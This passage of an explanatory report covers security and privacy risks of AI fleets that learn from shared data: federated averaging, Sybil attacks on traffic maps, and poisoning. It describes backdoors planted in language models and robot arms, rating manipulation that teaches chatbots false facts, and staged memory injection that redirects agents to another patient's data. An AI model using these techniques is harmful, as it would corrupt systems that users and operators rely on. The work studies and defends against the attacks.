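# Cybersecurity and privacy risks of connected AI systems that learn from data shared across many devices

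## How a fleet of devices learns from shared data, and who might attack it

Many consumer products contain a machine-learning model that improves with use across many devices. Examples include a phone keyboard that suggests the next word, a robot vacuum that distinguishes cables from shadows, and a chatbot that answers questions. The maker can gather evidence from many units about where the model goes wrong, train a better one and send it to all of them. Devices or software instances connected in this way form a fleet. The operator is the company or body that runs the servers the fleet depends on, a client is one device, user or organisation that contributes to the training, and a release is a new model or new software that the operator sends out.

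Attackers can feed the fleet false data, extract private data from the training process, or take over the channel that delivers releases to devices. The difficulty of these attacks depends on where the data is stored, what is sent to the server, and who can alter it in transit.

### One turn of the loop

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, uses the loop at full scale. Typed text needs no human labelling, because the model predicts the next word and the word the user types next is the correct answer. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes how the training worked at the time. In each round, the server sampled some hundreds or thousands of the available phones. Each phone downloaded the current model, trained it on text stored on the phone, and uploaded the resulting change in the model's parameters, called a model update. The server averaged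 the model updates, saved the result as a new checkpoint, and started the next round. After enough rounds, engineers tested the final checkpoint, compressed it if necessary, and released it to Gboard's users.

Phones usually take part only while they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives typical figures for this kind of training: 50 to 5,000 devices in a round, 500 to 10,000 rounds, and one to ten days in total. Users never see suggestions from the half-trained models. Engineers check the finished model by hand, try it on some devices while others keep the old one, and then release it in stages so that they can withdraw a bad version before it reaches most users.

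A model that goes to all users can be trained on only a minority of the available phones. In one 38-day run for a Japanese-language Gboard model, 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices contributed, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Phones that were available often, or at hours when few others were, were more likely to be selected.

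### Three places to do the training

An operator can organise the loop in three ways, which differ in what leaves the device.

The simplest way for a fleet to learn is to pool raw data. Devices upload typed text, camera frames or conversation logs, and the operator trains on its own servers. Staff can then inspect, label and clean the data, which helps protect against bad contributions. But the operator also holds a large store of personal material that an insider can misuse or a thief can copy. Removing names does not solve this problem. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) pointed out that combining an "anonymized" dataset with other data may still expose the people in it.

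Their alternative was federated learning, the design in the Gboard loop above. The examples stay on the device, which sends only a model update. McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but the second depends on the model. As they noted in a footnote, if the model treats a text as a bag of words, with separate parameters for each word, the non-zero entries in the update show exactly which words the user has typed.

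The third design sends the raw data to the server in encrypted form. Only programs approved in advance can decrypt it, and they run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), processor hardware that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can attest which program is running. Google has moved Gboard training to such a system. This design does not fit the older definition of federated learning from Avent and colleagues, which required raw data to stay with the client. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, replaced that condition with a set of privacy principles, chiefly that clients keep control over their data and over which programs may use it. A product that "uses federated learning" may therefore still send raw data off the phone.

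The change also reverses earlier advice. The 2019 survey, many of whose contributors worked at Google, strongly disfavoured sending raw examples to secure hardware because a hardware failure would expose the examples rather than just gradients. That objection still applies, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that current hardware of this kind has known limitations. The advantage of their approach is that outsiders can check which programs may access the data.

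In 2024 Daly and colleagues wrote that federated training was limited in practice to models with millions of parameters, and by September 2026 the Gboard system in secure hardware had trained models of up to 10 million parameters. Large language models can have hundreds of billions, so a chatbot of that size that learns from its users' conversations will, in practice, learn from pooled data.

### Gradients and federated averaging

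A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. The loss measures how wrong the model is on some examples. The gradient is a second list that gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training improves the model by moving each parameter a little in the direction opposite to its gradient entry, and the learning rate sets how far.

In federated learning each client does this on its own data and reports the change. The server then combines the reports by the federated averaging rule:

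new model = old model + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

Here Δₖ is the model update from client *k*, nₖ is the number of examples that client holds, and n is the total across all clients in the round. A client with more data gets more weight.

For example, a keyboard model might have a single parameter, currently set to 2, that estimates how many emoji people type per 100 words. Three clients hold 100-word samples of text. Each client's loss is half the squared error of the estimate, averaged over its samples, so the gradient is the estimate minus the client's average emoji count per sample. The learning rate is 0.5.

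| Client | Samples | Weight | Own average | Gradient at 2 | Model update after one step | Model update after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | −8 | +4 | +6 |
| B | 30 | 0.3 | 4 | −2 | +1 | +1.5 |
| C | 60 | 0.6 | 1 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

With one step each, the weighted sum is 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the new guess is 2.4. The true average over all hundred samples is 2.8, so the model has covered half the distance without any client sharing its text. This version, in which each client computes one gradient per round, is called federated stochastic gradient descent (FedSGD). In federated averaging (FedAvg), clients take several local steps between reports. If each client takes two steps, the weighted sum is 0.6 and the new guess is 2.6.

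FedAvg was designed for devices such as phones, which compute quickly but upload slowly. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than FedSGD. It also carries a risk that the toy example does not show. After the first local step, the clients' copies of the model begin to differ, and averaging different neural networks can produce an arbitrarily bad model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 examples. When the two networks started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. The server therefore starts every round by sending the same model to all the selected clients.

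The three-client example also shows both main weaknesses. The server normally knows the starting guess and the learning rate, so it can work back from A's report of +4 after one step to a gradient of −8, and from there to A's private average of 10. If A lies and reports +40, the weighted sum becomes 4.0 and the shared guess jumps from 2 to 6, higher than the averages of B and C, which together hold nine tenths of the data. The averaging rule doesn't check whether a report came from real text. Real models have millions of parameters, so working back from a report to the private data is much harder, but the averaging rule is the same.

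### Phones, hospitals and uneven data

The clients described so far are phones. Avent and colleagues call this the cross-device setting, and use the term cross-silo when the clients are organisations. Hospitals have jointly trained models on medical records, and banks have done so to detect fraud.

A cross-silo group typically has 2 to 100 members. Each member has an identifier, is almost always online, and can take part in every round. A cross-device population can include billions of devices. Any one phone will probably contribute only once to a given model, 5% or more of the phones in a round may drop out, and the server cannot address a particular phone by an identifier. This lack of identifiers helps privacy but makes security harder, because the server cannot build up a record of how each client has behaved.

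The survey concludes that an attacker who controls one client may be insignificant when the clients are phones but could have an enormous effect when they are organisations. If clients send model updates of ordinary size and the server weights them equally, one phone in a round of 5,000 supplies one five-thousandth of the average, while one hospital in a group of three supplies a third. But a client could offset this dilution by multiplying its update by 5,000, so the conclusion holds only where the server caps the size of the updates it accepts. An attacker can also enrol many false identities or simulated devices, known as Sybil devices. To guard against them, phones taking part in Gboard training had to present a token attesting that the client software was genuine. Zhang and colleagues describe the token, which contains no device identifier, as a protection against botnets.

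Uneven data makes the defender's job harder. In a data centre an engineer can shuffle all the examples and deal them out evenly. In a fleet every client's data reflects one user, one place and one stretch of time. Avent and colleagues sort the differences into five kinds:

- The inputs differ. People write the same word with different slants and stroke widths.
- The answers occur at different rates. Kangaroos turn up in Australia and in zoos, and some emoji are popular with one group and not with others.
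- The same answer goes with different inputs. Parked cars are covered in snow only in some regions.
- The same input goes with different answers. After the same few words, people in two regions will go on to type different things.
- The amounts differ. Some users type far more than others.

Timing adds to this. Phones tend to charge at night, so the clients available at a given moment come disproportionately from certain longitudes.

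Uneven data complicates security because honest clients send model updates that differ from one another. In the emoji example, client A was an outlier even before it sent a false update. A server that discards every unusual update will discard those from people who speak a minority dialect along with those from attackers, and in the federated design it cannot look at the underlying text to tell them apart. The founding paper, by McMahan and colleagues, made uneven data central to its experiments but left clients that send corrupted model updates outside its scope.

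### Kinds of harm

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. It sorts attacks by the property the attacker violates.

An integrity violation makes the model produce what the attacker wants. For example, a keyboard might recommend one brand whenever someone types the name of its competitor. An availability breakdown denies people a working service by making the suggestions useless or the system too slow. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information. NIST includes the model's parameters in this category, so stealing the model is a privacy compromise, as is exposing someone's messages.

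An attacker can corrupt a model by controlling some of its training examples (data poisoning) or by controlling its parameters directly (model poisoning). In federated learning, model poisoning means sending a crafted model update instead of an honestly computed one. Either attack can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen.

Vassilev and colleagues also classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows it fully, a black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read outputs, and a grey-box attacker falls somewhere between. They describe black-box attacks as the most practical, because the attacker needs only the interface that every user has. That advantage is smaller in federated learning, because the server sends the model to each client for training. Anyone who controls a participating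 device can therefore read the model's parameters, although the copy may be a few rounds old by the time they use it.

The taxonomy covers privacy leaks only from models already in use, so it omits the risk of a server reading model updates during training. It also leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to conventional cybersecurity, although a fleet relies on those platforms to collect data and send out releases.

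### Who is in a position to attack

What an attacker can do depends on their position in the system. Avent and colleagues distinguish people who control a client, people who control the server, engineers who see the models the server produces, and the outside world, which receives the final model. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) includes outsiders who intercept communications. For a fleet, the list should also include whoever publishes the releases, because they can change what a device runs whether or not any learning takes place.

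| Position | What they see | What they can change | What they might want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor, using the product through its normal interface | The product's outputs and their own data | The data and feedback that their device records | Results skewed in their favour, or a competitor's product made worse |
| Hijacker of a device, with full control of its software | The user's data on that device, and every model the server sends to it | The local data, the training code and the model update | A backdoor, a useless model, the user's secrets |
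| Network eavesdropper | The timing, size and destination of traffic, and its contents if encryption is missing or weak | Delivery, by delaying or blocking messages; their contents if the link is unprotected | Private data, a copy of the model, disruption |
| Operator or insider | Raw data in the pooled design; model updates, or only their sum, in the federated one; intermediate models | Which clients take part, how the server combines their work, which model it sends them | Data about particular people, a manipulated model |
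| Recipient of the finished model | Its outputs, and all its parameters if they control the device fully | Only the inputs they submit | Training data that the model has memorised, a copy of the model, inputs that fool it |
| Publisher of releases, or a thief of that power | The models and software meant for the whole fleet | What every device runs | Control of many devices at once, a backdoor, ransom |

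The contributor and the hijacker can be the same person, since the owner of a phone may take full control of it. A contributor can influence the model only through examples that the normal software will record and learn from, while a hijacker can write any numbers directly into the model update.

Attackers on the operator's side can have very different powers. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives. This also describes an intruder who can copy data but cannot deploy new code. An active server alters the model or the protocol to extract more. Some protections work only against the honest-but-curious server. Companies also divide access internally. At Google, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a team separate from Gboard ran the federated learning service, which gave nobody access to individual model updates. Authorised engineers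 could open the checkpoint from each round. Users have no way to confirm these internal rules and access controls from outside the company.

### Why a fleet is different

If someone tampers with an ordinary word processor on their own laptop, the damage usually stays on that laptop. With shared training, it can spread to other devices. In the emoji example, client A's false contribution changed the guess that B and C received, although their devices had no faults and no contact with A. A client that had never contributed anything would receive the same corrupted guess. Operators can reduce this effect by partly adapting each client's model to its own data, which Avent and colleagues discuss mainly as a remedy for uneven data. But because the adapted models start from a common one, one contributor can still influence all the others.

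The second property is that, after training, a release may go to hundreds of millions of devices, and any fault in it is copied to each of them. Staged rollouts catch faults that show up in ordinary use, such as worse suggestions or frequent crashes. They are far less likely to catch a backdoor, because it is designed to change the model's behaviour only on inputs the attacker has chosen.

Copying also affects privacy, because if a language model has memorised a sentence that one person typed, every recipient of the release gets a model that contains it. Zhang and colleagues give this wide access as their reason for applying their strongest anonymisation to the models sent back to users' devices. Copying also makes research easier for an attacker, who can buy one unit, study its model and software in private for months, and then use any weakness they find against every other unit running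 the same release.

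## False data and false feedback from devices and users

Contributors can corrupt what the whole fleet learns without directly changing the model's parameters, by supplying false labels, sensor readings, demonstrations or ratings. Their influence depends largely on how much similar data honest users have contributed. An attacker has to outnumber the honest users who have labelled the same kind of picture or driven the same road, but a few false examples may be enough if nobody else has contributed anything similar.

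### Flipped labels and hidden triggers

Label flipping means submitting real inputs with wrong labels. Suppose the maker of a robot vacuum asks owners to label photographs of thin dark lines on the floor. It has 100 photographs, of which owners marked 90 "cable" and 10 "shadow". After standard training, a classifier that cannot tell these pictures apart will give each one a 90% probability of showing a cable. The robot steers around anything rated above 50%. An attacker then uploads pictures of cables marked "shadow". With 81 of them added to the training data, the probability drops to 90/181, just under 50%, and every robot that receives the next release drives over cables.

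If the maker had started with 1,000 photographs in the same proportions, the attacker would have needed 801. So the attacker must supply a roughly constant share of the pictures of that kind, a little under half. Pictures of chairs and doorways don't count toward that share, so the attacker's share of the whole dataset can be far smaller.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker picks a trigger that almost never appears in honest users' pictures, such as a small green sticker, photographs cables with the sticker beside them, and labels those pictures "shadow". Training on these pictures ties the answer "shadow" to the sticker. The model still gives its old answers for pictures without a sticker, so the maker's accuracy tests look normal. Later the attacker puts a sticker next to a real cable, and the model answers "shadow". Adding more photographs from honest users does little to undo the rule,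 because none of them shows a cable beside a sticker with the correct label.

Many devices contribute readings, such as position, speed or temperature, that no person labels. An attacker can falsify these readings directly, or change a sensor's physical surroundings so that a working sensor produces a misleading reading.

### Traffic maps and the price of an identity

Traffic maps are the simplest case because the attack works without any neural network. Phones report their positions, the server calculates their speed, and the map colours the road accordingly. In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert published a video of himself pulling a cart of 99 smartphones through Berlin while Google Maps showed a traffic jam. Android Authority (2020) reported that the jam appeared only while the cart was moving and the street was otherwise empty. Weckert confirmed in an interview for Android Authority's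 *One year, 99 phones* (2020) that the demonstration was real. Google replied good-humouredly that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some regions but could not yet recognise wagons.

The cart required 99 phones, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) showed in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* that an attacker can use software instead. They studied Waze, a navigation app that had about 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013. At first, they created false vehicles with phone emulators, programs that imitate a whole phone and accept any GPS position the operator types in. To protect real drivers, they ran their tests on empty roads in the small hours and stopped if another Waze user came near.

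On an empty road one slow virtual car was enough to produce a jam. The map turned red when traffic fell below about 40 mph on a highway, 20 mph on a local road and 15 mph on a residential street. To learn what happens when honest drivers are present, the researchers sent a slow group and a fast group of virtual cars past the same spot and compared the speeds that Waze displayed. The following formula fitted the results:

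displayed speed = (M · v + m · a) / (M + m)

M is the number of cars in the larger group, v is that group's speed, m is the number of cars in the smaller group, and a is the ordinary average speed of all the cars. If three false cars report 10 mph and two real ones report 65 mph, the ordinary average is 32 mph, but the formula gives (3 × 10 + 2 × 32) / 5 = 18.8 mph, well inside the range for a jam. With two false cars and three real ones, it gives 56.2 mph, and the map shows a clear road. Giving the majority more weight protects the map when most reports are genuine but helps the attacker when most are false. In a 50-minute test, three slow virtual cars that kept looping back sustained a jam on the map against two fast ones.

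Getting a majority took little computing power. A laptop could run only ten emulators, so Wang and colleagues worked out how the app communicated with the server and replaced each emulator with a short script. One ordinary server then ran 1,000 virtual vehicles, using 11% of its memory and 2% of its processor. A single script could register 1,000 accounts in a day. A later requirement to confirm accounts by text message did not help much, since attackers could use older versions of the interface or disposable phone numbers.

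Waze also let drivers report accidents and police, and removed a report after two consecutive users marked it "not there". False vehicles could keep a false report on the map by driving past and thanking the sender. Google Maps displayed the invented accidents without checking them, but did not show the invented jams. The researchers also used the same scripts to follow their own test vehicle through Los Angeles to its destination. They repeatedly requested the users near a given point and captured 16 of the 18 positions the vehicle sent. An April 2016 version of the app made such tracking harder by reporting positions only while the user was driving and hiding the start and end of each trip.

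These results explain why an operator cannot trust a report just because many devices agree on it. An attacker can use scripts to simulate many vehicles at almost no cost. Limiting how many reports each account may send has the same weakness, because an attacker who can create 1,000 accounts a day can easily get around the limit by using more of them.

Device attestation, which Gboard's training uses, makes false data harder to submit. Secure hardware in the phone provides a signature confirming that the phone's software is genuine, and the server ignores unsigned reports. Attestation would block Waze scripts that cannot obtain a valid signature, but it would not have stopped a cart of genuine phones running genuine software, because it doesn't check whether a phone is travelling in a car. It also excludes honest people with old or modified phones and makes the operator dependent on whoever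 issues the signatures.

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence based on physical meetings between phones. The server asks one phone to broadcast a random code over wi-fi, and a nearby phone proves it is close by sending the code back. In highway tests, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were within 80 metres of each other. Over months, the meetings form a network in which real drivers are linked to many other real drivers, while scripted vehicles connect to the rest only through the few physical phones their owner drives around. An algorithm follows short random paths outward from a few trusted points, such as known public wi-fi stations, and gives low trust to accounts that the paths rarely reach.

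In a simulation with 10,000 real users and 1,000 false ones, the ranking separated the two groups almost perfectly when the attacker used one physical phone to link them. The attacker needed at least 500 phones to make the ranking no better than guessing, which would make the attack much more expensive. The network was synthetic, however, and results in a real city might differ. The scheme uses some battery power and gives the operator a sensitive record of which users have been near each other. It would also tend to rank new users and people on quiet roads as less trustworthy, because they have met few other drivers.

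### A fixed share or a fixed number

A traffic map discards old reports within about half an hour, but a trained model keeps what it has learned. Researchers long measured attacks on language models by the percentage of training data an attacker controls. This suggested that larger datasets were safer, because even 0.1% of hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) is a huge amount of text.

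Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

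Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

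The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, yet the result was about the same. The pattern also held for a second backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, and for fine-tuning finished models to answer harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning tests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

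The gibberish backdoor is narrow. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it right after the main training, before the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. They did not test whether it would survive those stages. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. In its summary, Anthropic limited the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

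In a follow-up a year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous attack, meant to make an agent that operates a computer's command line download and run an attacker's script. They poisoned only the initial training data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then put each model through three stages of clean training to make it a working agent. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a target company's machines.

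The file-path backdoor survived all three stages at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or roughly 500,000 documents. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command on about half of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The rare string worked on only 10.5% of prompts within 32 attempts. Tests without a trigger showed almost no sign of either backdoor, and ordinary performance matched that of clean models. Documents that stated the rule in prose, for example in a fake note about a software fix, worked far better than imitation chat transcripts. They are also harder to recognise, which makes them harder to filter out of training data.

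With 250 documents, however, the attack succeeded on no prompts in any of Hu and colleagues' five runs. With 2,500, it succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in a single run of a 4-billion-parameter model and on almost none or none in the smaller models. So 250 documents are not always enough. The new experiment changed both the behaviour and the later training, and it does not show which change raised the requirement. It also leaves open whether any fixed number is enough for this kind of backdoor. With 50,000 documents, the attack using the rare string succeeded on 20.8% of prompts in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% in a larger model trained on more text. Those were single runs, and results in this study varied widely. Three runs at the 0.1% rate with the same settings ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

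Poisoning that doesn't rely on a trigger seems easier to remove from larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added slanted comments to public discussions to make models prefer one named entity over another. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a model with 65 million parameters went from choosing the favoured entity 55% of the time to 74%. Instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, removed more than half of that shift, and over 85% of the shift in models ten to twenty times larger. In contrast, Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor. One plausible reason is that ordinary instruction data affects how a model compares two entities but not how it responds to a secret trigger, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

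Damage to a model's general quality appears to depend on the share of its training data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models at several poisoning rates and measured their perplexity on clean text, which rises as predictions get worse. The relative increase was close to C · εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted constants that change with model size and training time. Standard smooth theories predict that a equals 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, which they attribute to the influence of rare examples in the data. Whichever explanation is right, an attacker who wants to make a large model generally worse needs far more poisoned data than one who wants to implant a single hidden behaviour.

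A fleet's growth alone is therefore a weak defence against backdoors. Suppose, for illustration, that 250 examples are enough and the operator accepts at most five per user. The attacker then needs 50 accounts, whether the fleet has ten thousand members or a hundred million. A per-user limit is worth having, but its protection depends on how hard accounts are to get. It also restricts the users who contribute most, who often have the most unusual and useful data.

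If the operator records which account supplied each example, when, and through which software, it can later remove everything from a bad source and retrain. Hu and colleagues also recommend preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. They warn that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poisoned data, because a small amount is enough for an attack. Retraining a large model is expensive, and a record linking examples to people is a privacy risk and conflicts with designs like Gboard's, where the attestation token carries no device identifier.

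### Robot arms that learn from demonstrations

A robot arm can learn a task by copying recordings of a person steering it through the task. The datasets are often small, and outside operators may supply the recordings, so one contributor can provide a large share of them. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, tested the consequences on two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. One task was to sort screws by colour into two containers, and the other was to collect parts from a table and place them in position.

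They altered five recordings, a tenth of the set. In each, they placed an everyday workshop object at the edge of the camera's view, away from the task, and changed one stretch of the movement so that the arm let go of the part while lifting it. They left the rest of the recording unchanged. After training, the arm was supposed to work normally until that object appeared on the table, and then drop a black screw or a coil of solder wire.

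| Arm and task | Task done correctly, no trigger | Attack carried out, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| FANUC, sorting | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FANUC, collecting | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| xArm, sorting | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm, collecting | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Ten trials per cell are too few to compare one arm or task with another, but they leave little doubt that the backdoor works. Conventional safety monitors would probably miss it because they check for collisions, excessive force and joints pushed past their limits, and a dropped screw involves none of these. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues point out that the same technique could make a robot insert a battery the wrong way round, though they did not test this.

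Retraining on a small amount of clean data did not repair the model. Even with the largest amount tested, the attack succeeded in three of five trials, and the robot never completed the task with the trigger in view. A filter that ran during operation worked much better. It identified the parts of the camera image that mattered for the task and erased suspicious objects elsewhere that drew the model's attention, before the image reached the model. The robot then finished the task in all five trials with the trigger present, although the paper also counts one of those trials as a successful attack and does not explain the overlap.

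On a small onboard computer, the filter reduced output by about 9%, from 32 task cycles to 29 in ten minutes. The researchers call that negligible, but it might matter in a factory. The filter caused no loss on a desktop graphics card. A trigger on the workpiece or the arm would get past the filter, because the filter does not erase those areas.

With a dataset this small, the cheapest defence may be to have a reviewer watch every recording. If the five poisoned recordings are one in ten, there are about fifty in all, and the reviewer would see the arm drop a part five times. This takes staff time and becomes impractical once thousands of robots send in recordings every day. The operator then needs provenance records to decide which contributors to check first. Asking several unrelated people to demonstrate each task would also help, but the operator would have to pay for more demonstrations.

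### Ratings as a training signal

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, was an early example of users corrupting a conversational system. Users sent it abusive messages, and it began posting racist ones. Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

Today's chatbots usually learn from users in a less direct way, through ratings. The operator stores a prompt, the model's answer and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It can train a separate reward model to predict ratings and then adjust the chatbot to score well, or it can train the chatbot on the ratings themselves. Methods of the second kind compare the model in training with a frozen copy of itself. For an answer y to a prompt x, they calculate

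r = log [ p(y given x, new model) / p(y given x, frozen copy) ]

KTO and DPO are two such methods, and neither checks whether an answer is true. KTO raises r for answers with a thumbs-up and lowers it for the others. DPO takes pairs of answers and raises r for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can teach a chatbot false information even when users can only vote on its answers, not write them. The attacker asks the chatbot to flip a coin and give one of two replies, for example that a "wag" is an African jungle animal, or that no such species exists. The attacker then votes for the false reply or against the true one, depending on which comes up. The coin flip matters because there would be nothing to reward if the model never produced the false reply, and the vote would teach it little if it always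 did.

The researchers simulated such votes and used them to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 rated examples. Before training, the model picked the false statement about invented entities in 5% of two-option questions. After training, it did so in 51%, and in 65% when the attacker's prompts had also included the question. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

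The number of poisoned ratings again mattered more than their share of the total. In tests with false financial headlines, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false option 73% of the time, though the untouched model already chose it 34% of the time.

The effect is much weaker when the model answers freely. At the standard setting it didn't volunteer the false facts at all, and with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000 it did so in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was the exception, since after 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's open-ended solutions switched off the check that a web connection is genuine. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact. They describe the results with DPO as comparable, but their figures are 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones,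 so the training method may matter a good deal. They trained only small open models. They also tested the much stronger GPT-5, but only to check that it would follow the coin-flip instruction.

Some operators limit the influence of user ratings for other reasons. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chat model in commercial use, reports that the model's developers found predictions of thumbs-up votes unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to vote at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and often didn't vote on useful clarifying questions. The developers therefore used the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers, which reduces the influence of both malicious and honest voters.

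Some developers have shortened the time between collecting user feedback and updating the model. The company behind the coding tool Cursor described a system that turns user interactions into rewards and can produce a new checkpoint every five hours, using billions of tokens each time. The company reasons, soundly, that real users are a better guide than simulated ones. But five hours leaves little time to notice that a group of new accounts is rewarding the same odd behaviour. There is no evidence that anyone has attacked Cursor in this way.

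The operator could address this by holding new ratings for some days before retraining, limiting how many each account can contribute, removing accounts that act together, and comparing the retrained model with the old one before release. It could also drop ratings on prompts that dictate the answer, which would stop the coin-flip trick in its present form. These measures would slow improvement, including the correction of real faults. Tests also cover only what their designers think of. A code security test would probably catch the disabled connection check, but designers would not think to include questions about wags.

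### Memory shared between users

An AI agent can also learn without retraining, by keeping a memory. After each task, it saves the user's request and the reasoning steps it followed. When a new request arrives, software converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compares it with the embeddings of stored requests. The software then adds the few closest records to the prompt as worked examples, which the model tends to imitate. If all users share one memory, a record that one person created can shape the answer another person gets minutes later.

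Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, exploited this with an attack they call MINJA, in which the attacker only types requests. Suppose the aim is that a medical agent asked about patient A should return the data of patient B. A bare request about A would lead to correct reasoning and a harmless record. So the attacker proceeds in stages:

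1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false explanation, for instance that A's data is now stored under B and the agent should look there.
2. The agent repeats the explanation at the start of its reasoning, looks up B, and saves the whole exchange.
3. The attacker asks again with a slightly shorter explanation. The agent retrieves the earlier record, follows its example and fills in the missing part.
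4. After four or five rounds of shortening, the explanation has gone. The memory now holds a normal-looking question about A followed by reasoning that leads to B.

A doctor who later asks about A will probably retrieve such a record, because the questions are similar. Dong and colleagues tested the attack on a medical records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests planted the intended record, and 76.8% of later requests from victims produced the intended wrong reasoning. That second rate was 57% for swapping patients in one hospital dataset and nearly 99% for the GPT-4o shopping agent.

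The tests favoured the attacker because the memories began empty or with four records, and for each target the attacker made 10 or 15 planned attacks among 30 to 50 ordinary requests. On the patient-swapping task, adding honest records by raising the ordinary requests from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 69% to 31%. On the other two datasets tested, the rate stayed above 80%. The researchers suggest that honest records compete for the few places in the prompt on the patient-swapping task because its questions are short and similar across patients. Here again, honest data helps only where it resembles the attacker's target.

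*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) described the conditions behind the original success rates as idealised and tested defences on agents that handle health records. One defence scored each memory for trustworthiness and gave older records less weight. The threshold was hard to set because the system rejected every record if it was too strict and missed subtle attacks if it was too lenient. Dong and colleagues had found a similar trade-off when they asked GPT-4o to screen incoming requests. A general instruction to flag anything risky caught 123 of 135 attacks on the patient data but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests. A specific instruction to look for data moved from one patient to another caught 131 of the attacks on the patient data but none of those on the shopping agent.

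Later work disputes how realistic the threat is. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that many agents save only selected facts from a conversation, which defeats earlier attacks, and proposes an attack designed to survive this selection. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that previous attackers needed access to the memory or to the victim's agent, and instead studies poison that arrives through tools, such as a web page the agent reads and remembers. The attacker needs no account for this route. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against malicious instructions in text only partly cover memory poisoning. It also finds that saving and retrieving memories more freely, which helps agents with long tasks, gives attackers more openings.

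MINJA depends on a memory shared among strangers. Dong and colleagues say this design is common and cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting. That setting lets OpenAI train on conversations, but it does not place one user's memories in another user's prompts. Giving each user a separate memory blocks the attack unless the attacker takes over the victim's account. However, the agent then loses the benefit of other users' experience, which is the reason for sharing memory. A hospital might compromise by sharing records only among its own staff and labelling each one with its author, so that it can trace and delete a bad entry.

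## Malicious model updates in federated learning

In federated learning, an attacker who hijacks a device can bypass the operator's training code and write the model update directly, whereas false labels, ratings and recordings all pass through that code.

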